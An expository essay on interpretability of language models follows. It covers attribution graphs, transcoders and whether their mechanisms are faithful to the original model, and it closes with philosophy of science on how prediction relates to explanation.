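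Leaving out inactive features also makes a graph's predictions less accurate. When an experimenter removes one feature, another that was inactive may switch on, and an ordinary graph has no node for it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests a correction that keeps the inactive features in the graph and recomputes which features are active after each change. The experiment removed features from an SAE at one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and predicted the effect on the features of an SAE at the next layer. The ordinary graph's median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change, where predicting no change would score 1, and the correction reduced it to 0.121. However, the corrected graph is harder to read, because a graph is kept small largely by leaving out inactive features.

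### What one graph implies about other prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. Each is evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, but it may not operate elsewhere. For example, they found that Haiku chooses a rhyming word before it writes a line of verse. Features for candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the new-line token before the line. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may plan only sometimes, or the CLT may lack features for the words the model plans.

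Researchers can test generality by making graphs for related prompts and exchanging their parts. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph for Oakland has the same form, with California and Sacramento. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore works for at least two states.

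Birardi and Paulo extended this test to all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states, using Gemma 2 2B. They first checked when each graph's features were active on four or five related prompts, to find out what each feature responds to. One feature is weakly active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, so a reader who saw only that graph might think the feature detects "is". On the other prompts it is much more active, always just before the word "capital", so it seems to promote that word.

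The swap changed the model's answer to the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The success rate varied greatly with the subject.

| Task | Pairs | Features grouped by role | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
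| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of feature groups and many strengths for each pair, and the success rates count the best result. The random features got the same search, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of features. No single combination and strength works for every pair, and swapping the city, state and capital together was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the failures come from their grouping, the graphs or the CLT.

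Researchers usually recognise a shared mechanism by finding the same features in two graphs. Because a large dictionary splits general features into narrow ones, a model can use the same mechanism on two prompts through different features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generality they found as a lower bound.

Researchers can also compare graphs without matching features. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reduces each graph to statistics such as the number of features left after pruning, the influence of the error nodes and the density of the connections. A classifier then uses these statistics to look for mistakes in a model's reasoning. The idea is that a sparse, fragmented graph may mean the flow of information has broken down. Such a classifier could work across many prompts, but the statistics alone would not show what the model was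 computing when it went wrong.

### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

As with per-layer transcoders, part of every edge is the same on all prompts. For the direct route through the residual stream from CLT feature $s$ to feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues call this fixed part the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, the sum runs from the layer of $s$ to the layer before that of $t$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. Listing all these weights would in principle give a diagram of the replacement model's connections that holds for every input.

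In practice, the list of a feature's strongest connections is hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, even if they are never active on the same text. Many of the strongest connections for a feature that promotes the names of games had no clear relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, even among the top one-in-a-million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

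To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. An example target is active on 1% of tokens, always with strength 1, and has three possible sources.

| Source | Virtual weight | When it is active | Filtered weight |
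|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never together with the target | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | With strength 4 whenever the target is active | 2 |
| C | −5 | Where it keeps the target switched off | 0 |

The filter correctly removes A, whose large weight has no effect on real text, and moves B to the top. But it also removes C, which matters because it keeps the target from activating. Ameisen and colleagues found many more readable connections with this method, but they acknowledge that it handles inhibition badly and can make very small weights look important. The virtual weights also leave out everything that passes through attention.

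### Addition as a partial success

Restricting the list of features to one subject worked better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least ten of their 10,000 addition problems, and most of the connections between these features made sense. Features for the two numbers feed "lookup" features, such as the 6-plus-9 feature they had at first mislabelled. The lookup features feed features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5.

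A short argument shows why the model needs the lookup step. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from the first number and one from the second, so for any feature that reads both numbers directly,

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1+4 and 2+3. If its threshold is zero, the left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, where the sum is not 5. Getting from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum thus takes at least one intermediate step.

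The same pathways appear in Haiku's graph for 36+59. One computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. Inhibiting the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

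Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could check every feature completely. Outside arithmetic, they found the global connections hard to understand, with some exceptions. For example, Haiku's features for harmful requests take input from features for specific kinds of harm.

### Explaining a single case

The graph for the Dallas prompt implies what would have happened if different features had been active, which a list of the active features would not. If the Texas features cause the answer "Austin", then suppressing them should change the answer, and replacing them with California features should produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues confirmed both predictions in the original model. This is enough to explain one output without a general theory of how the model works.

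An attribution graph combines general facts with facts specific to one prompt. A virtual weight is the same on every prompt, so the direct part of an edge implies that the source will push the target by a known amount whenever the source is active. This holds for the replacement model, but for the original model only if the transcoder is faithful. The attention patterns and error terms are recorded from the prompt. Where the answer depends mostly on these, as in the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph is closer to a description of what happened on that prompt.

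The Dallas graph explains one answer, but it doesn't show how the model finds capitals in general. A reader would need many more graphs or interventions to learn that. Ameisen and colleagues say that the field should aim for features and connections that are valid on all inputs, and that their own graphs are valid only locally. Their argument about lookup features comes closest to a general explanation, since it applies to every pair of numbers and not just to 36 and 59.

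## Same output, different mechanism

Selection sort and insertion sort are programs that put numbers in order. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among the ones before it. Both turn 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3. After one step, though, selection sort has 1, 3, 2, while insertion sort still has 2, 3, 1.

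You can't tell from the finished lists which program produced them, but you can find out by changing a number partway through. If you change the first number to 9 after the first step, selection sort returns 9, 2, 3 because it has already settled that position. Insertion sort returns 1, 9, 3.

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its results by the same steps as the original. Researchers test for this by perturbing both models and comparing the effects. Two sorting programs can produce the same output by different steps, but Olah points out that transcoders have less freedom. Each transcoder has to match the original's activations after a single nonlinear step, and two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. However, a transcoder can still use a different mechanism from the original within that one step. Olah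 shows how in a toy model, which he presents as a preliminary result.

### A transcoder that memorises

The original in Olah's toy takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on lists of these numbers learns almost exactly the two features for each $x_i$ implied by the formula.

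Olah then made one list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$. The original has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original computes.

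The sparsity penalty favours memorising because the original's method needs three active features on $p$, one for each 1, while the memorising feature is just as accurate on its own. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the sparsity penalty and the frequency of the repeated list.

Language models memorise some repeated passages, and in those cases a transcoder feature that memorises the passage describes the model correctly. But training favours such a feature in the transcoder whether or not the model has memorised the passage.

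### Comparing slopes

With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 5$, the repeated list gives $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature's activation is $2 \times 3 - 5 = 1$ and the output is exactly right. If the first number is lowered from 1 to 0.9, the original lowers the first output to 0.9 and leaves the other two at 1. The transcoder's feature drops to $2 \times 2.9 - 5 = 0.8$, so all three of its outputs fall to 0.8.

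The Jacobian collects these responses in a matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$. For the first three numbers, near $p$,

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

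$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here it is 27. Changing $\lambda$ can't bring it below 2, because a single feature always moves the three outputs together, while the original moves them independently. Three separate features bring it to zero. Computing the full matrices would take a great deal of computation in a real model, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which amounts to nudging both networks in the same random direction. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

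A transcoder can satisfy the new Jacobian term without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so an L1 penalty barely penalizes it, but its output changes steeply with the input, and the transcoder can use that slope to correct its Jacobian. A penalty closer to a count of active features, such as the tanh penalty, reduces the benefit of using such features.

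Matching the model's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response, which belongs to the active feature, and nine weak ones that come from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that copied all ten would present interference as part of the mechanism. Some mismatch is therefore acceptable, but how much is unclear.

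### Slopes in trained transcoders

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, with a normalized error of 0.01, but the directions its features write were far from the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. The SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

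Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured Jacobians in real models. For a per-layer transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between its Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. (The memorising feature in the example above would score 0.58 on $p$, though a three-number toy is hardly comparable.)

Nearly all of that agreement came from "neuron features", whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. Neuron features alone scored the same 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up around half of the feature activations in late layers. Researchers adopted transcoders largely because neurons are hard to interpret, so it is awkward that these transcoders match the MLP best where they copy its neurons.

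The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron, and a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. A genuine feature spread over many neurons could match poorly for the reason Olah gives. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only slopes, not the effects of larger interventions. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In most of their TopK training set-ups, the features that recurred in a second run with a different random seed were mainly neuron features, and many of the others had stayed close to their random starting directions.

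They also tried keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and adding a small trained linear correction. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but their weaker activations were harder to interpret.

Transcoders did better than neurons on fine-grained concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most strongly active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to 0% for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features. If it doesn't, some of the extra readability comes from features that describe the text well but poorly reflect the model's computation.

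### How cross-layer transcoders shorten a path

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can be unfaithful in another way. Ameisen and colleagues chose them partly because they shorten the chain of causes a reader has to follow. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, paths from the prompt's tokens to the output averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), both with 10 million features. These averages come from a single pair of graphs, but paths were also shorter with CLTs over a larger set of prompts.

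CLTs need fewer features than PLTs mainly because of how they handle amplification. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early becomes relatively weak unless later layers write it again. PLTs need a new feature each time this happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces them with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers. Its graph is easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break the chain.

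In the same PLT graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. If the original model also works this way, the CLT has removed a real part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because a CLT's causal structure differs from that of the model it imitates.

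Olah's point about matching every step gives less assurance that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses the same mechanism as the original model. A CLT must still produce the right output at each layer, but the features that produce it may read from the residual stream many layers earlier.

### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a CLT can skip a step that certainly exists. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes

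$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons,

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1),$$

and the second has one, $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$. If $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $h = 1$. The sum is 2, so $i = 1$ and the expression is true. If either pair is equal, the sum is at most 1 and $i = 0$. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition plays no part.

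A PLT trained on this model recovered both steps. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the whole expression was true. The CLT also reconstructed everything perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected an equal pair and cancelled the outputs that should be zero.

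The shortcut works because one step is enough to get the answer on these inputs. A simplified version is

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d)}{2} - 1\right),$$

with one term for each of the four choices of signs. When both pairs differ, exactly one term equals 1. Otherwise all four are zero.

In the original model, the answer depends on what the first layer passes to the second, and the model can't produce the answer if that connection is cut. A graph made from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would show the inputs leading straight to the answer and would wrongly imply that the connection doesn't matter.

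This also suggests how to tell a skipped step from harmless amplification. In amplification, several layers only repeat a feature, so the later ones write in much the same direction as the earlier ones, and breaking the link between them should leave the result largely intact. In a skipped step, a later layer turns one feature into another, so the directions differ and breaking the link should change the result.

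### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

A CLT feature that is already active can write to another layer with little increase in the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated. Two decoder vectors of length 1 therefore contribute $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ to the penalty when they belong to one feature, and $1 + 1 = 2$ when they belong to two equally active features. With one such vector for each of $N$ layers, the contributions are $\sqrt{N}$ and $N$.

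The tanh in the penalty increases the discount. Leaving out the overall weight $\lambda$, the costs are as follows.

| Activation times $c$ | One feature, two decoder vectors | Two features, one vector each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

A strongly active feature already has a sparsity penalty close to the maximum of 1, so using another decoder vector barely increases it. In a TopK CLT, another decoder vector adds no penalty, because TopK limits only the number of active features.

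However, doing two steps at once usually takes more features. In the toy model, an average of 1.25 of the original neurons are active across the 16 inputs, while the trained CLT had about two active features. A CLT that copied the neurons would have been sparser than the shortcut, as long as bias terms supplied the constant part of each output. The discount favours skipping steps, but it probably isn't the only reason training found the shortcut here.

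The obvious correction is to add up the lengths of the individual decoder vectors in the penalty, so that $N$ unit vectors count as $N$. The researchers had not tried this, but one reader who tried it with CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh may partly explain this, since it caps each feature's penalty at 1 however the length is measured. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would then take less compute and the longest shortcuts would be ruled out, but it would split features that persist through many layers.

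### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers. In the PLTs, trained jointly on the same data, the number of active features per token was similar across layers.

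They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With PLTs, the contribution to the top output token built up roughly evenly over the layers, whereas with the CLT nearly all of it came from features in the first two layers.

Both results are consistent with CLTs skipping steps, but also with CLTs merging long chains of amplification into early features, as their designers intended. In the Gemma comparison, different teams trained the two dictionaries, so some of the difference may come from training.

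Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two open CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined computations from several layers wouldn't resemble a single neuron either.

In a case study on the MIT software licence, the PLT and CLT graphs suggest different mechanisms for the same output. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce the word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that much of the prediction comes from general grammar and the rest from memorised features. In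 the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, many of which just identify tokens. This looks like pure memorisation, and the researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features.

In further tests, the verb-list features were active in the right places on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. This is good evidence that the features capture something general that can influence the original model's output, but it doesn't establish that the model normally relies on them to produce "sell". The researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate structure may be an artefact of the PLTs.

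### Whether the steps matter when the outputs agree

One reader of the Boolean experiment objected that a one-layer CLT with the right outputs may be good enough, whatever steps it takes. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction, and that the original used two steps.

Another reader said that faithfulness is really about new inputs, and asked for cases where the CLT and the original give different answers. The natural place to look is inputs other than 1 and −1, where the simplified shortcut above can fail. With $a = c = 0.75$ and $b = d = -0.75$, the original has $e = g = 0.5$ and returns 0, but the shortcut returns 0.5. So in this toy model, a wrong prediction on inputs outside the training data would have revealed the wrong mechanism.

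The researchers agreed that such tests are useful but denied that faithfulness just means passing them. For example, two networks could multiply every new pair of numbers correctly, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication. The reader was happy to let the researchers define faithfulness, but cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to false predictions about new inputs.

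The disagreement narrows once predictions include the effects of altering the network. The two multipliers give the same answer for every pair of numbers, but they would respond differently to damage halfway through a calculation, as the two sorting programs did. Anyone who wants to remove a feature from a model, or change what it does, needs an explanation that gets the steps right as well as the answers.

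### Disturbing the original and the replacement

Interventions on the original model are therefore the main check on an attribution graph. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features, they took the features from the transcoder but read the answer, "Sacramento", from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that this makes the check partly independent of the replacement model, because a replacement model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original.

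Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually freeze attention when they disturb a feature. The feature's direct effect on a later one then depends on the same linear weight as the edge in the graph, so the test is almost bound to confirm direct edges. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, the informative test is to disturb A and see whether C also changes. In their case studies, they also typically disturbed several features at once, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the layer where the intervention worked best.

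An intervention can also appear to succeed because of how it is scored. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the study of rhyme planning with open models and open CLTs. It first counted an intervention as successful if the line ended in the injected word's rhyme group. But steering often put the injected word at the start of the line, and lines that merely repeated the word were also counted. Controlling for this reversed the sign of the effect. The conclusions also depended on how features were chosen. Searching for features by the direction they write found ones close to the point where the word is produced, while attribution found planning features.

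Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs were fairly good at identifying which effects would be large. The result is weaker evidence that they predicted the exact size of the effects, and it is no evidence that they predicted the direction, because both quantities were unsigned.

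A stricter test compares the whole internal state of the two models. The researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and measured how activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The similarity and error are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

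Further on, the agreement became much worse. The direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and its size could be wrong by a large factor. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are partly responsible, because the original model rescales its activations after a disturbance and the local replacement model doesn't. They conclude that their graphs may be accurate at a coarse level but could be much better.

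PLTs were not clearly better or worse than CLTs. Their responses pointed in about the right direction as often, and their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then built up slightly faster. The test therefore provides no evidence that CLTs are less faithful overall, but because it averages over many disturbances, it could easily miss a skipped step on a particular prompt.

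Larger dictionaries did not make the CLT more faithful by this test. As the dictionary grew, the direction of the response became slightly less accurate and the errors in its magnitude got worse, even though reconstruction error and interpretability scores both improved.

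## What it means to say that prediction and explanation pull apart

The cross-layer transcoder in the Boolean experiment predicted every output of the original model but gave a false account of how the original computed it. This shows that a model can predict accurately without explaining correctly. Some philosophers of science make the stronger claim that improving prediction tends to reduce understanding, and a few hold that it must. The experiment may not support either of these stronger claims.

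### From one logical form to two

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that prediction and explanation have the same logical structure. They held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the circumstances. For example, all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and someone heated this gas that way, so it expanded. The argument is a prediction if you give it before the event and an explanation if you give it afterwards.

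The law must be more than a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the gas law with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which, if true, is true only by chance. Hempel also thought that an argument from such a law gives understanding, because it shows that the event was to be expected.

The standard counterexample is a flagpole. A pole of height $h$, with the sun at angle $\theta$, casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$. The pole's height and the sun's angle explain the length of the shadow. You can use the same law to deduce the height from the shadow, $h = s\tan\theta$, and this predicts equally well, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

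James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) accounts for the difference in terms of interventions. On this view, to explain something is to answer "what if things had been different?" questions about it. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but changing the shadow with a second lamp does not change the pole's height. Similarly, suppose storms follow 80% of low barometer readings but occur on only 10% of days. A low reading helps predict a storm, but if someone pushes the needle down on a random day, the chance of a storm is still 10%.

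If explaining a system includes predicting the effects of interventions on it, then explanation is a kind of prediction. Researchers test such predictions when they perturb a replacement model and the original in the same way and compare the effects. The claim that prediction and explanation pull apart is therefore most plausible for predictions about a system that nobody intervenes on.

### When the false model predicts better

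Statisticians have disagreed about how their methods should balance prediction and explanation. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) describes one group who assume a model of the process that produced the data, and another who treat that process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought his profession relied too heavily on the first approach, and that the most accurate predictors are usually hard to interpret.

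Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) makes a more surprising point, which is that even the true model can predict worse than a false one. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias comes from a wrong model, and variance from estimating the model on limited data. Suppose a factor affects the outcome with a coefficient of 0.1, and the factor and the noise both have a variance of 1. If the factor is unrelated to the others, leaving it out adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the error. Including it means estimating its coefficient from $n$ observations, which adds about $1/n$. That is 0.02 with 50 observations, so the false model, which omits the factor, predicts better than the true one, but with 200 observations it is only 0.005, and the true model predicts better.

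### Trade-offs between virtues of a model

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists can't maximize generality, realism and precision in the same model. They can describe one population in realistic detail and predict it exactly, write simplified equations that are general and exact, or give up exact numbers and study qualitative relationships. These virtues serve goals such as understanding and prediction, which Levins called "overlapping but not identical". His trade-off is therefore between the virtues of a model, not directly between prediction and explanation.

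Later writers disagreed about how strong Levins's claim was. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that in some cases the three properties can't vary independently, which would rule out a necessary trade-off. Levins complained that they had turned a discussion of model building into one about models. Odenbaugh defended him in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, reading the thesis as a practical one about what biologists with severe limitations can do with complex systems. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006) interprets Levins's central aim as justifying the use of several idealized models.

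Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguish three kinds of trade-off between a model's virtues. In a strict trade-off, every gain in one virtue brings a loss in the other. A weaker kind only prevents both from increasing at once. In the weakest, which they name after Levins, both can increase up to a point but can't reach their maximum together.

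Some trade-offs of this sort follow from logic. The claim that a population grows by 1 to 3% a year is true of every population that grows by exactly 2%, and may be true of others. Making the claim more exact can therefore never make it true of more populations, whatever method a biologist uses.

### Three strengths of the claim

Applied to prediction and explanation, the claim can have at least three strengths.

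| Claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissociation: a model can have one without the other | The barometer | A single clear case | Proof that the two always go together |
| Practical trade-off: with present methods, gaining one costs some of the other | Brain models, on Chirimuuta's account (below) | The best available models, compared at equal cost | A new method that improves both |
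| Necessary trade-off: no method could avoid the cost | Exactness and generality in the growth example | A proof, or a firm limit on what people can understand | One possible model that escapes the cost |

Dissociation is easy to establish, and few people now dispute it. A historical trend from simple, inaccurate models to complex, accurate ones is not enough to establish a practical trade-off, because the people who built the later models may not have tried to keep them simple. If a model is worse than it needs to be, someone can improve its predictions and its explanation at the same time. Testing for a trade-off therefore requires comparing the best models that anyone can build with a given amount of data and computation.

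Examples alone cannot show that a trade-off between prediction and understanding is necessary. That requires a proof, which needs precise definitions of both terms, and "understanding" rarely has one. López-Rubio and Ratti, whom Crook and Kästner quote, nevertheless write that as predictive performance increases, the possibility of a mechanistic explanation "necessarily decreases".

### Chirimuuta's two cases

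The most detailed argument for a lasting trade-off comes from neuroscience, in Chirimuuta's *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020). The paper examines models of what neurons compute, which relate the firing of neurons to something outside the brain, such as an image or an arm movement. Chirimuuta takes her test of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can recognize its typical consequences without exact calculation. An oracle that always gave the right answer would not provide understanding by this test.

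Her first case is the motor cortex, the brain area from which engineers read intended movements to control a cursor or robotic arm. An algorithm from 1986 gives each neuron $i$ a preferred direction $p_i$ and adds up these directions, weighted by the firing rates $r_i$:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_i r_i\, p_i .$$

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at a rate of 10 and one that prefers "left" fires at a rate of 4, the predicted movement is down, tilted about 22 degrees to the left. You can see the rough answer without calculating it. The algorithm wrongly assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread and that firing follows a cosine curve around each of them, but it predicted movement surprisingly well.

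Later decoders kept the linear relationship and added an assumption about the movement's path to smooth out noise. Recurrent neural networks then let users reach targets still faster and were less affected by daily changes in the neurons' responses. But these networks learn the relationship from data without any stated hypothesis, and their builders can't describe even roughly how firing relates to the speed of a movement.

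The second case is vision. Early models added up the light falling on the parts of the visual field that excite or inhibit a neuron, then converted the sum into a firing rate. They predicted responses to dots and bars but failed on natural images. Models that included inhibition between neurons still fell short. Convolutional networks succeeded, and one trained only on flickering noise made fairly good predictions for natural scenes.

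Chirimuuta gives four reasons why the older models are easier to understand. Scientists can draw them as circuits, and the models express hypotheses about the neural code, are nearly linear and have explicit equations. The networks lack all four features, and she thinks this is inseparable from their accuracy, since they predict well by approximating a very complicated nonlinear function. Even written out, that function would have too many terms for a reader to see how changing one would affect the result. She therefore expects the trade-off to last. She limits this claim to systems with complex nonlinear dependencies, especially where scientists want predictions outside the laboratory, and accepts that elsewhere a model can be both accurate and intelligible.

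The networks can be used to answer some of Woodward's questions, such as how a neuron would have responded to a different image. On a stricter reading, an explanation must also make explicit how the response depends on the image, and the networks don't. Chirimuuta leaves open which reading is right. Her main complaint is that the networks don't show why neurons compute this function and not another. The older vision models came with a reason, which was that the function would process visual information efficiently.

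Chirimuuta argues that a false model can give more understanding of the brain than a truer one, because understanding need not rest on true or even approximately true explanations, a position called non-factivism. The brain is too complex for people to grasp as it is, so any model they can grasp has to simplify and distort it. Scientists kept using the 1986 algorithm after experiments had contradicted its assumptions.

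Her cases are good evidence that a model can predict well without being easy to understand, but weaker evidence that understanding falls steadily as prediction improves. The second generation of models predicted better than the first, and she counts both as intelligible. The large loss of intelligibility came with the switch to neural networks. Her argument that the trade-off will last also depends on comparing models with each other. A network with thousands of terms will always be harder to understand than a sum of a few, but that doesn't determine how much scientists can learn about the brain from each.

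### Crook and Kästner's reply

Crook and Kästner argue for this last point in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*. They grant that a single model may become harder to understand as its predictions improve. But neuroscientists study the model only to understand the brain, and they can learn more about the brain by partly understanding an accurate model than by fully understanding an inaccurate one.

They illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who both want to predict a quantity that depends on five factors. Bob adds up two of them, which he can do perfectly. Alice uses a better formula with a different weight for each factor, but she always forgets the fifth and sometimes mixes up the weights. Suppose the true formula is

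$$y = 0.8f_1 + 0.9f_2 + 0.7f_3 + 0.2f_4 + 0.1f_5$$

and the factors are 5, 10, 20, 10 and 10. The right answer is 30. Bob gets 15. Alice gets 29, or 28.5 if she also swaps the first two weights. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the phenomenon better.

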